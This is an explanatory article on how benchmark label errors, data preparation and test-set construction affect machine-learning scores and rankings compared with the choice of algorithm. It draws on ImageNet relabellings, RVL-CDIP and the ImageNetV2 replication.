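# How Benchmark Data Quality and Choice of Algorithm Affect Machine-Learning Results

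## What a benchmark score depends on

Machine-learning models are programs that learn a task from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Researchers compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed datasets with scoring rules. According to the textbook chapter *Datasets*, this approach took hold in speech recognition in the late 1980s, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, backed shared speech recordings to measure progress. A good benchmark score is now the usual evidence that a new method improves on older ones. But benchmark datasets contain wrong answers and duplicate records, and they reflect arbitrary choices about what to test. Researchers have measured how much these faults affect results, compared with the choice of model.

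MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 1998, is a small benchmark. Its common version has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image has a label, the digit that counts as correct. In benchmarks made of questions, the labels form the answer key. A learning algorithm uses the training images to adjust the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit the labels. The model then classifies the test images, which were not used in training, and its accuracy is the share of predictions that match the labels. The division of the data into parts is called the split. Many datasets also have a validation set, which researchers use to compare settings before the final test.

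A benchmark score depends partly on the model's architecture, or structure. A linear classifier gives every pixel a weight and adds up the results, while a convolutional network such as LeNet-5 slides small pattern detectors across the image. On the MNIST leaderboard of February 1999, which the same chapter reproduces, the linear classifier got 12.0% of the test images wrong and LeNet-5 got 0.95% wrong. Preparing the data also affects the score. A nearest-neighbour method, which gives each image the label of the training images most like it, had an error rate of 5.0%, slightly worse than a small two-layer neural network's 4.7%. Straightening slanted digits cut the nearest-neighbour error rate to 2.4%, which is better than the network did on the raw images but worse than the 1.6% it achieved on straightened ones. Straightening lowered the linear classifier's error rate only to 8.4%, well above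 LeNet-5's 0.95%.

So a score depends on the algorithm, on the data that trained the model and on the data that test it. In the notation of Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a learning pipeline $\mathcal{P}$ turns training and validation data $S^{tv}$ into a model, and the score is that model's average error on separate test data $S^{o}$:

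$$\text{score} = \hat{R}_e\big(\mathcal{P}(S^{tv}),\, S^{o}\big)$$

Changing the training and validation data $S^{tv}$ produces a different model, while changing the test data $S^{o}$ or correcting its labels can change the score without changing the model. Bouthillier and colleagues kept the algorithm fixed on five tasks and varied one source of randomness at a time, with 200 repetitions for each. Redrawing the data changed the score most, partly because of ordinary sampling error. The network's random starting values generally produced less than half as much variance. Together, the fluctuations were about as large as the individual improvements reported in papers on these benchmarks.

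A dataset's name does not always identify the data that produced a score. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes how several versions of Iris, a set of flower measurements and one of the most popular small datasets, circulated for years. In one version, the 90th flower has a petal length of 5 instead of 4. Published accuracies on Iris may therefore not be comparable.

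The data-centric view is that improving the data often raises or changes results more than improving the algorithm, and that data deserve more research effort. *Data-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a paper from the campaign for this view, describes the data-centric method as improving the data while keeping the model fixed, and presents it as a complement to work on models.

### Three meanings of "matters more"

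"The data matter more than the algorithm" can be true in one sense and false in another. In the weakest sense, called a score shift, a change in the data moves one model's score by more than the gap between rival models. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports a clear example. RVL-CDIP is a benchmark of 400,000 scanned pages, which models sort into 16 document types. It contains only images, so anyone testing a model that uses text has to extract the words with character-recognition software. Changing only that software, with the architecture held fixed, moved accuracy by 4.1 to 8.3 points. Successive generations of LayoutLM, a family of document models, differ by only 0.19 to 0.82 points. A half-point lead between models in two papers therefore means very little if the papers used different software.

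Across a wider range of models, reported accuracies on RVL-CDIP run from 88.6% for AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to 98.8% for LayoutLLM, a recent model that combines image, text and layout. That 10.2-point gap is larger than any software effect that Larson and Leach measured.

A stronger claim is that changing the data causes a rank change, meaning that the order of the models changes. Scores can shift a lot without a rank change. If every model drops eight points, the order stays the same. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls rankings, rather than scores, the main scientific product of benchmarks, because the rankings of image models carry over well between datasets and their accuracies do not. It does not extend this claim to current benchmarks that combine many language-model tasks, where adding a few weak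 models can reorder the top ones.

Rankings are less reliable when the top systems have similar scores. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) points out that in its field, where systems pick the right dictionary sense of a word in context, a few percent of wrong annotations can decide the order of leading systems that are within a point of one another. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) had already raised the same concern about ImageNet, the best-known image benchmark, in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

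"Matters more" can also refer to the variation in results across many runs. Researchers collect scores from many combinations of data and algorithm, then use analysis of variance to calculate how much of the variation each accounts for. The data can account for most of it even when the models rank in the same order on every dataset. For example, if two models score 90% and 91% on an easy dataset and 60% and 61% on a hard one, the choice of dataset accounts for 99.9% of the variation in those four scores, but the second model scores higher on both.

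The shares also depend heavily on which algorithms are compared. *TabReliBench* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 recent models for tables of data on 160 classification datasets, and nine of them on 81 datasets with numerical targets. Most of the variation came from differences among datasets. On the numerical tasks, adding five older methods increased the share explained by the choice of model and its interaction with the dataset. The 11 recent models resemble one another, so the choice among them explains little of the variation.

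van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, found a similar pattern for sparse autoencoders, tools that split a language model's internal activity into separate features. To rate such a tool, researchers have one language model describe each feature and another score the description. In one set of tests the choice of text corpus explained 50% of the variation in scores and the autoencoder's architecture 11%. In another, the random draw of example texts explained 59% and architecture less than 7%. They compared only three architectures, all of them sparse autoencoders, and the differences in average score between these were mostly small.

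*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) reports nearly the reverse. AI agents designed and ran experiments on detecting vehicle collisions, and the choice of architecture explained 94% of the variation in accuracy. Settings within an architecture explained the rest, so the result does not compare the effect of the algorithm with that of the data. It does show that how much a choice explains depends heavily on the range of options. Among 2,039 runs with the same main network, the choice of the other architectural component explained only 3.5% of the variation.

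Results are also harder to interpret when they come from published papers instead of a designed experiment. Shepperd, Bowes and Hall (2014), in *Researcher bias*, pooled 600 sets of results from 42 studies that used machine learning to predict which parts of a program contain defects. The choice of algorithm explained 1.3% of the variation, and the research group that did the work explained 31%. *Comments on "Researcher bias"* objected that groups tend to have their own datasets and input measurements, so the data cannot cleanly separate the effects of group, dataset and measurements. It re-analysed the data and found that the group mattered less than the family of measurements. Shepperd, Hall and Bowes (2017), in *Authors' Reply to "Comments on 'Researcher Bias'"*, answered that the re-analysis had used only 21% of their data. The 31% remains hard to interpret, but neither side's argument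 implies that the algorithm explains much of the variation. Zhao and colleagues avoid this particular problem because they ran every model in a comparison on every dataset.

### What correcting the answer key does to a score

For wrong labels, simple arithmetic shows when a score shift becomes a rank change. Suppose a share $e$ of the test items has a wrong key. On such an item a model can give the truly right answer, which the faulty key marks as an error. It can match the wrong key and collect a point it does not deserve. Or it can give some other wrong answer, which earns nothing before or after the correction. Let $c$ be the model's rate of truly right answers on the faulty items and $m$ its rate of matching the wrong key. Those items contribute $em$ to its accuracy before the correction and $ec$ after it. The sound items contribute the same amount both times, so the correction changes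 accuracy by

$$\Delta = e(c - m).$$

If model A leads model B by a gap $g$, B overtakes A when $\Delta_B - \Delta_A > g$. The error rate $e$ only limits this difference. Because each $\Delta$ lies between $-e$ and $e$, the two changes can differ by at most $2e$. Correcting a benchmark with 2% wrong keys can therefore never reverse a lead of more than 4 points. The difference reaches $2e$ only if one model repeats every wrong key and the other gets every faulty item right.

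Take a test of 1,000 items, of which 100 have wrong keys ($e = 0.1$):

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 900 sound items | 720 | 738 |
| Matches the wrong key on the 100 faulty items | 40 | 10 |
| Truly right on the 100 faulty items | 50 | 80 |
| Accuracy before correction | 76.0% | 74.8% |
| Accuracy after correction | 77.0% | 81.8% |

Model A leads Model B by 1.2 points before the correction and trails by 4.8 after it. The correction raises A's score by $0.1 \times (0.5 - 0.4)$, or 1 point, and B's by $0.1 \times (0.8 - 0.1)$, or 7 points, so B gains 6 points on A. B was already better on the sound items, and A led only because its undeserved score on the faulty items was 30 points higher.

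If both models instead match the wrong key 10 times and give the right answer 80 times, with the sound items as before, correcting the key raises A from 73.0% to 80.0% and B from 74.8% to 81.8%. Both scores rise by 7 points, so B's lead stays at 1.8 points, even though the original answer key is just as bad as in the table.

The method of repair also matters. Deleting the 100 faulty items from the test in the table gives A 80.0% and B 82.0%. B still leads, but by 2 points instead of 4.8, because B was much stronger on the deleted items.

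Errors in a benchmark's answer key often affect models alike. In *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a benchmark on how the running time and memory use of code grow with its input, every model is scored against the same wrong labels. The paper corrupted a random 15% of the labels, repeated this 400 times, and compared all 45 pairs of models. Treating the errors as if each model had its own set of bad labels overstated the uncertainty about the gap between two models by two to three times.

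Random labelling errors are less of a problem than errors related to the model's own, because a model rarely gives the same wrong answer as a careless labeller. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, worked out bounds on a model's true error rate when the model's mistakes and the labeller's are related. Training data can create that relation. By Larson and Leach's criteria, about 10.5% of the labels in RVL-CDIP are wrong, and the errors follow a pattern. Of the pages labelled "letter" that Larson and Leach moved to another category, 84% are memos. A model trained on such pages learns to label those memos as letters, and is marked correct when it does so on the test set.

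LayoutLLM's 98.8% is hard to explain any other way. If a round 10% of the test labels are wrong, the model must have matched the wrong label on at least 88% of the mislabelled pages, because its predictions differed from the labels on only 1.2% of all pages. Correcting the test labels alone would then lower its score by at least 7.6 points. The task would still be feasible for models trained on better data. When Larson and Leach repaired the training and test data together, along with the benchmark's other faults, the 13 models they retrained were 0.9 to 2.9 points more accurate than on the original data.

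*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) separately measured the points that models gain and lose when labels are corrected on ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that an earlier model had failed to classify. About a third of its images from ImageNet have no correct label. Guo first added the newly found correct answers and kept the old ones, so no model could lose points. The best of 103 models rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. Guo then counted as correct only objects that human annotators had found in the picture, and dropped images that showed none of ImageNet's categories. On the remaining images, the same model scored 64.3% with the old labels and 65.3% with the new ones. It gained points on 26% of its former errors and lost them on 13% of its former successes, but it had far more successes than errors, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled. The models' ranking changed little, with a rank correlation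 of 0.93 between old and new (1 means identical), and no model in the top ten moved by more than two places.

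## Wrong labels in ImageNet and nine other test sets

ImageNet's builders searched the web for each of 1,000 object names, showed people the resulting pictures and asked whether each one contained the named object. As Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues explain in *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), this invites mistakes because people judged one name at a time. Someone shown a school bus might accept the label "passenger car" without knowing that ImageNet also has a class for school buses.

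Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller's *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* examines ImageNet and nine other widely used datasets for errors like this. Six of the ten contain images, three contain text and one contains sound clips. Checking every item would have cost too much, so the researchers used models to flag suspicious labels and paid people to check those.

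### How confident learning flags a label

Confident learning, the method that produced the list of suspect labels, compares each label with the prediction of a model that was not trained on that label. To get these predictions, Northcutt and colleagues trained a model on the training set, fine-tuned it on part of the test set and used it to predict labels for the rest, rotating the parts until every test item had a prediction. For ImageNet, they started from a publicly available pretrained ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers.

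The prediction for an item $x$ is a list of probabilities, one for each class. Models are more confident about some classes than others, so a single cut-off for all of them would work badly. Confident learning gives each class $j$ its own threshold, which is the average probability of $j$ across the items labelled $j$:

$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j} \hat{p}(j; x)$$

Suppose the images labelled "tiger" have an average tiger probability of 0.7. An image labelled "cheetah" then counts as a probable tiger if its tiger probability is at least 0.7. An image that passes several thresholds counts towards its most probable class.

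Confident learning then tallies these counts for every pair of label and probable class, and rescales them to match the number of items under each label. The share of items whose label and probable class differ is the estimated error rate, $\rho$. An item's margin is the probability of its given label minus that of the most probable other label. In a test set of $n$ items, confident learning flags the $\rho n$ items with the lowest margins.

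Northcutt and colleagues showed each flagged item to five workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. For the two largest datasets, they checked only a random sample of the flagged items. The workers saw clear examples of the labelled class and of the class the model predicted, then chose whether the item belonged to one of the two, both or neither. If fewer than three of the five chose the given label, it counted as an error. The checks took about five seconds per image and cost $1,623 in total.

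| Dataset | Items | Flagged | Confirmed errors / items checked | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 10,000 | 100 | 15 / 100 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (small images) | 10,000 | 275 | 54 / 275 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 (small images) | 10,000 | 2,235 | 585 / 2,235 | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 (images) | 29,780 | 2,360 | 458 / 2,360 | 1.54% |
| ImageNet (images) | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 / 5,440 | 5.83% |
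| QuickDraw (doodles) | 50,426,266 | 6,825,383 | 1,870 / 2,500 | 10.12% |
| 20news (forum posts) | 7,532 | 93 | 82 / 93 | 1.09% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 1,310 | 725 / 1,310 | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | 9,996,437 | 533,249 | 732 / 1,000 | 3.90% |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 20,371 | 307 | 275 / 307 | 1.35% |

The ten error rates average 3.3%. Caltech-256, QuickDraw and Amazon Reviews have no official test set, so their figures cover the whole dataset. The ImageNet figure covers the 50,000 validation images, which researchers use for testing because the official test labels are not public. The spread in error rates makes sense given where the labels came from. People wrote MNIST's digits by copying a set sequence. QuickDraw's doodles come from an online game in which players had to draw a given object, and some drawings are unfinished or show something else.

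The 3.3% is a minimum, because the workers never saw the unflagged items. To estimate how many errors had gone unflagged, the authors and an experienced labeller reviewed 1,934 ImageNet images, spending over a minute on each. They found a problem with 16% of the unflagged images, which would put ImageNet's total error rate near 20%. Much of that figure depends on what counts as an error. More than half of the unflagged problem images show the labelled object along with an object from another class. If the original label counts as right on such images, the review implies an error rate of about 9%.

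### Rankings before and after correction

Of the 2,916 confirmed errors in ImageNet, 1,428 had an obvious replacement, because at least three workers chose the class that the model had suggested. These images make up the correctable set, $\mathcal{C}$. On the other 1,488, the workers chose both classes, chose neither or failed to agree, and Northcutt and colleagues left those images out. They call the remaining 48,512 images the pruned set, $\mathcal{P}$. Noise prevalence is the correctable set's share of it:

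$$N = \frac{|\mathcal{C}|}{|\mathcal{P}|} = \frac{1{,}428}{48{,}512} \approx 2.9\%$$

They then scored 34 ready-trained models from PyTorch and Keras, two software libraries for machine learning. On the full test set, correcting the labels left the ranking essentially unchanged. On the correctable set alone, the order changed dramatically:

| Model (library) | Matches the old label | Matches the corrected label | Rank on old labels | Rank on corrected labels |
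|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (PyTorch) | 6.5% | 82.4% | 34 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch) | 13.5% | 73.7% | 20 | 2 |
| ResNet-152 (PyTorch) | 15.3% | 70.5% | 5 | 16 |
| ResNet-50 (Keras) | 14.9% | 66.8% | 9 | 28 |
| NASNet-large (Keras) | 19.6% | 66.3% | 1 | 29 |
| AlexNet (PyTorch) | 11.1% | 59.0% | 31 | 34 |

All six models predict the corrected label far more often than the old one. But NASNet-large still predicts the old, wrong label on a fifth of these images, three times as often as the much smaller ResNet-18.

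The previous section's formula for the effect of a correction explains why the full ranking does not change. With 2.9% of the labels corrected, NASNet-large gains 1.4 points and PyTorch's ResNet-50 gains 1.8. This narrows the gap by only 0.4 points, while Beyer and colleagues list the two architectures 6.5 points apart on the original labels.

Northcutt and colleagues went on to calculate how common the correctable images would have to be before a weaker model came out ahead. They kept all of these images, with their corrected labels, and removed randomly chosen images from the rest of the test set. If a model's accuracy is $A_C$ on the correctable set and $A_B$ on the other images, its expected accuracy at noise prevalence $N$ is

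$$A(N) = N A_C + (1 - N) A_B.$$

"Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks" reports that ResNet-18 overtakes ResNet-50 when images with correctable label errors make up 9% of the ImageNet test set, about three times the actual 2.9%. Reaching 9% means deleting roughly 32,600 of the 47,084 other images.

Northcutt and colleagues compared ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 using corrected ImageNet labels throughout. ResNet-50 was still ahead when images whose original labels were wrong made up 2.9% of the test set, their real prevalence in ImageNet. ResNet-18 wins only if their share rises to 9%, an increase of about 6 percentage points. In the 2025 lecture *Benchmarking (in) AI research*, Vanschoren gets this backwards, saying that "Reducing label noise by only 6% makes ResNet-18 outperform ResNet-50".

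Even the 9% is hard to reconcile with the scores in the table, where ResNet-18 leads PyTorch's ResNet-50 by 8.7 points on the correctable set. The two would tie at 9% only if ResNet-50 led by about 0.9 points on the other images. PyTorch's standard versions of these networks are about six points apart on ImageNet, and with a gap that size the formula gives a tie at around 40%.

Northcutt and colleagues suggest that smaller models may be the better choice where labels are noisier than ImageNet's. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because all 34 models were trained on ImageNet's own training set. An application with noisier labels would usually have noisier training data too, and the experiment included no models trained on such data.

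### The model that chose the images

The reversal on the correctable set has another weakness, which Northcutt and colleagues do not discuss. An image could enter the set only if the flagging model flagged its label as a possible error and the workers then agreed with that model's prediction. The corrected label is therefore the flagging model's top prediction on every image in the set, so that model would score 100% on the corrected labels and 0% on the old ones, however well or badly it recognises mislabelled images in general. None of the 34 tested models scores 100%, so none of them is the flagging model, but some may resemble it.

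To see how much resemblance could matter, suppose three models each classify 70% of all mislabelled images correctly, and the first does the flagging. Only images that it got right can enter the correctable set. If the second model's successes are unrelated to the first's, it would score 70% on that set. If the third model resembles the first, it might score 85%. The third would then appear 15 points better than the second, although they are equally good. For comparison, the observed gap between ResNet-18 and NASNet-large is 16 points.

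Some of the published scores fit this explanation. ResNet-18 is 8.7 points ahead of the next model, while the models ranked 2nd to 12th are all within 2.6 points of one another. Small size cannot easily explain this lead, because ResNet-34, the next size up, scores only 72.6%, and two SqueezeNets, among the smallest networks in the comparison, finish just above AlexNet at the bottom. ResNet-18 also matches the old labels less often than AlexNet, even though AlexNet is a much weaker classifier.

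The software library seems to matter as well. The top 12 models on the corrected labels all come from PyTorch. Seven architectures appear in both libraries, and for six of them the PyTorch version scores higher. ResNet-50 ranks 2nd in PyTorch and 28th in Keras, so the architecture alone cannot explain either rank. NASNet-large appears only in Keras, where it scores half a point (seven images) below ResNet-50. The difference between the libraries could come from resemblance to the flagging model, from differences in training, or from how each library prepares the images.

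The human check did not remove the bias, because crowd workers tended to favor the model's suggestion. On the same flagged images, crowd workers accepted the suggested class in 24.7% of cases and experts in 17.7%. For example, crowd workers changed the label on a picture of a camel spider from "tick" to "scorpion", though both labels are wrong.

The results could have been different on the images that the model did not flag. The expert review found a clear replacement label for 3.2% of them, or roughly 1,400 images across the whole validation set. The correctable set is about the same size, but Northcutt and colleagues did not score the 34 models on these images. The flagging model was less likely to disagree with the original labels there, so models that resemble it would probably score lower on these images with corrected labels than on the correctable set.

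Northcutt and colleagues found the same pattern in CIFAR-10, but the evidence is weak because its correctable set has just 18 images. The small VGG-11 got 12 of them right and the larger VGG-19 got 7. The flagging model for CIFAR-10 was also a VGG network, so having a similar architecture would not obviously favour either model.

### Two relabellings of the whole validation set

Later relabellings of ImageNet did not depend on a single ResNet-50, so they better test whether strong models repeat the dataset's errors. Beyer and colleagues produced one, called ReaL, in 2020. They collected candidate labels from six models and had five people judge each candidate, allowing an image to have several correct labels. When all six models agreed with the original label, the researchers kept it without checking. This spared them from checking about half of the images, but it also preserved any error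 that all six models shared.

The ReaL labels changed scores considerably but left the ranking almost the same. ResNet-50 rose from 76.1% to 82.9%, and the best single model from 88.4% to 90.6%. Part of the rise comes from accepting several answers per image and from dropping 3,163 images that ended up without a label. Only two neighbouring pairs changed places among the 30 systems that Beyer and colleagues list. NASNet-large's lead over ResNet-50 shrank from 6.5 points to 4.6. Neither was among the six models that proposed labels, so the smaller lead is some evidence that NASNet-large had benefited from quirks in the original labels.

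Beyer and colleagues found more direct evidence in images with several correct labels. Pictures labelled "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A model that picked at random among the objects present would match the original label only 30% of the time. Two of the strongest models matched it 71% of the time, and VGG-16, an older network, 60%. These models had apparently learned which object ImageNet's labels tend to name. Some of this preference may reflect which object is prominent in the picture, but it would not raise a model's score under ReaL.

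The newest relabelling, ReImageNet, comes from *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026). Seven trained annotators went through all 50,000 images and drew boxes around the ImageNet objects that stand out at first sight, revising the class definitions as they went. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. A third of the images have several correct labels.

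The estimated error rate depends on who relabels the images. Guo compared ReaL with ReImageNet after setting aside images on which ReImageNet's annotators were unsure. Of the original labels on the remaining images, 15.7% are wrong according to ReaL and 11.1% according to ReImageNet. Only 56% of the labels that are wrong according to ReImageNet are also wrong according to ReaL.

Correcting the labels changes the order of the ten models that Volkov and colleagues tested, but the top two and bottom three keep their places. EfficientNetV2, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet's labels, falls from third to fifth as two versions of SigLIP2, a model that learned to match images with captions, move ahead of it.

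The ranking changes on mislabelled images, the 2,763 to which ReImageNet gives exactly one label that differs from the original. EVA-02, the best of the ten models overall at 91.4%, comes last on these images with 35.6%. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model that handles text and images, comes first with 46.1%, despite being nearly 14 points behind EVA-02 overall. So the kind of reversal that Northcutt and colleagues reported also appears when no ResNet-50 guides the relabelling.

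However, the reversal does not follow model size or strength in any simple way. The four models that Volkov and colleagues class as supervised all score between 35.6% and 36.7% on these images, and these differences are about as large as sampling error would produce. Models that learned mainly from image captions or general web data score clearly higher, at 43% to 46%. Repeating ImageNet's errors therefore seems to have more to do with learning from ImageNet's labels than with network size.

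These scores also show how selective the correctable set was. The models that Northcutt and colleagues tested matched its corrected labels 59% to 82% of the time, while much newer models score only 36% to 46% on the 2,763 images. The correctable set contains only images that a classifier had already got right, whereas ReImageNet's annotators could correct a label whether or not a classifier had recognised what was in the image.

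ReImageNet may have its own bias in favour of the SigLIP models, because its annotators could see the top 20 predictions of OpenCLIP, which, like SigLIP, was trained on images and captions. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that such suggestions may nudge annotators, and they warn that labels based on agreement between models could entrench the biases of current architectures. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), an earlier relabelling of 625 classes, also displayed 20 predictions per image. To guard against selection bias, it added a test on expert labels for the weasel family.

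Guo measured this kind of bias in a separate audit, where three classifiers suggested alternative labels to two AI judges. Correcting the labels raised those three classifiers' scores by 9.6 points on average and other top models' scores by 8.7. The 0.9-point advantage is small, but it could determine the order of models as close as EfficientNetV2 and SigLIP2.

### Why hard benchmarks collect wrong labels

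When models get nearly everything right on a benchmark, researchers often build a harder one from the items that models still get wrong. A correct answer is also marked wrong when the label is wrong, so this method collects labelling errors along with difficult items. Guo measured the effect by running 66 classifiers on ImageNet's validation images and keeping only the images that all 66 got wrong, which left 1,892. Among those with a clear verdict from ReImageNet, 61% have a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images.

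The reason is a matter of proportions. Let $\pi$ be the share of wrong labels in the whole set, $f$ the share of all images that survive the screen and $c$ the share of mislabelled images that survive it. The share of wrong labels among the survivors is then

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}.$$

Here about 21% of the mislabelled images survive the screen, but only 1.6% of the correctly labelled ones do. The mislabelled images go from a small minority to the majority because they are about 13 times as likely to survive. Making the screen stricter increases the share of wrong labels among the survivors by a factor of about 1.4 each time the number of survivors halves.

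Another 26% of the surviving images have a correct label but show several labelled objects, so a model may have named a different one. These images are not what a benchmark builder is looking for either. Only 11% show a single, correctly labelled object that none of the 66 classifiers recognised. On ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the test set, 67% of the images that survived the same screen had wrong labels.

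Careful selection by people can prevent much of this. ImageNet-A's builders started with photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong and hand-picked clear pictures of single objects. Without seeing any model predictions, an annotator working for Guo found wrong labels on 10% of the 140 images whose labels could be judged right or wrong. That is no higher than the rate in ImageNet, although the sample is small.

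ImageNet-Hard, whose corrected scores the previous section described, was less protected against wrong labels. About half of the best model's original errors were on images for which none of the accepted labels was correct. That model gained 8 points under Guo's lenient rule, which still accepts the old labels, but only 1 point under the strict rule, which does not. The 1-point gain is within the margin of error.

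For the strict scores, Guo left out 697 images in which ReImageNet's annotators found no object from any ImageNet class. The best model matched the original label on 51% of them. An earlier version of the analysis compared the model's old score on all the images with its strict score on the smaller set, which gave a gain of 2.7 points. About 1.7 of those points came from dropping the 697 images.

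Correcting labels can also change conclusions about a whole family of models. ImageNet-Hard's images were selected using CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. With the original labels, 22 models of this kind scored on average 3.7 points lower on ImageNet-Hard than their ImageNet scores would predict. Guo's corrected answers raised them to 2.1 points above the prediction, but this reversal relies partly on labels from the AI judges. On the half of the benchmark with human corrections, the models were still 8.4 points below the prediction, compared with 12.5 points below before correction.

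Guo then built a cleaner set of hard images, starting from the 5,735 validation images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong. The cleaner set contains the 444 of these that show only the labelled object according to both ReaL and ReImageNet. A separate group of 36 models averaged 22% accuracy on the 5,735 images and 44% on the 444. Their rankings on the two sets had a correlation of 0.85, and one model moved by eight places.

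## New test sets collected in the same way

A harder test of a ranking than correcting a benchmark's labels is to replace its pictures with new ones collected in the same way. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. Researchers had been tuning models against the same test images for almost a decade, and many suspected adaptive overfitting, meaning that models had come to fit those particular images and would do worse on new ones.

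For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues gathered photographs from Flickr, which the original builders had also used, and kept to pictures uploaded in about the same years. At least ten Mechanical Turk workers looked at each grid of 48 candidates for a class and picked the ones that showed it. The share of workers who picked an image is its selection frequency. The grids also contained some original ImageNet images, so the researchers could measure both sets in the same way.

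They then chose ten new images per class so that the selection frequencies matched those of the original images. If 40% of the original goldfish pictures had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish pictures would come from that range. After removing wrong pictures by hand, they had 10,000 images, now known as ImageNetV2. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 new pictures from the larger collection behind the original, and two of the researchers labelled them.

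Every model did worse on the new images, by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The order hardly moved. These are some of the ImageNet results, with each model's rank among all those tested:

| Model | Original images | New images | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet-large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
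| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| Inception V3 | 78.0% | 66.1% | 23 | 24 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 30 | 30 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors (pre-neural method) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

The largest changes in rank in the table involve PNASNet-large and NASNet-large, which scored 0.4 points apart on the original images and have the same rounded score on the new ones. Each new score has a margin of error of about 0.9 points, so these changes mean very little.

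Recht and colleagues compared the fall in accuracy with the history of ImageNet's annual competition. They used top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the label is among the model's five best guesses. The best model of 2018 scored 96% on the original test set and 90% on the new one. The competition's winners had reached 89% in 2013 and 93% in 2014, so the fall equals about five years of progress. A 2013 model would also have lost points on the new images, so the 2018 model could still be better than the older one.

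If adaptive overfitting had caused the fall, the later models should have suffered most, since they came after more years of tuning on the same images. They did not. On ImageNet, a straight line describes the relation between old and new accuracy well:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \times \text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2\%$$

A one-point lead on the old images thus became a lead of about 1.1 points on the new ones. On CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that overfitting could still have lowered every model's score by about the same number of points, which would not change the slope.

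### Why the new images were harder

Recht and colleagues suspected that the way they selected images had lowered the scores, so they built two more ImageNet test sets from the same Flickr candidates. In the main set, the average selection frequency was 0.73, and models averaged 11.8 points below their original scores. One of the additional sets drew from images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7. Its average frequency was 0.85, and models averaged 3.2 points below their original scores. The other used the ten most often selected images in each class, and models scored 2.1 points higher on it than on the original test set.

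Three sets of pictures from one source, all checked for correct labels, gave average accuracies up to 14 points apart. That is about as wide as the range among all the convolutional networks tested, excluding AlexNet and a few networks built to match it. Judged by score shifts alone, the choice of pictures mattered more than the choice of network.

Models still scored lower on the main set, even though it had been designed to match the original in selection frequency and, by the researchers' own measurements, was slightly higher, at 0.73 against 0.71. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced this discrepancy to the small number of workers who judged each image.

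Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how often people in general would pick an image. Suppose eight of ten pick a certain Flickr photograph and eight of ten pick a certain ImageNet image. The Flickr photograph's true selection frequency is probably lower, because the Flickr candidates include many poor matches, while the ImageNet images had already passed a quality check when the dataset was built. The Flickr photograph is therefore more likely to have scored high because of which workers happened to see it.

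Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching fair coins with rigged coins that always land heads. After ten flips of every coin, about one fair coin in 1,024 has landed heads every time. Its record is identical to a rigged coin's, and only more flips would reveal the difference.

A simplified calculation gives the size of the effect. Let $s$ be an image's true selection frequency and $n$ the number of workers who judge it. Assume that the frequencies follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, with numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for the Flickr candidates and $\alpha+1$ and $\beta$ for ImageNet. Matching on the workers' votes then produces a mixture:

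$$p_{\text{new}}(s) = \frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{ImageNet}}(s) + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{Flickr}}(s)$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 2$ and ten workers, the new set behaves as if 71% of it had ImageNet's quality and 29% came from the unfiltered candidates. With 40 workers, the unfiltered share drops to 9%, but it stays above zero for any finite number of workers.

Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers judge each image, with old and new images side by side. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new set was harder after all. Both figures are higher than those of Recht and colleagues, probably because the later study paid more and admitted only workers with good records. But the original data show the same bias. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five of the original workers per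 image instead of ten, the fall in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14.

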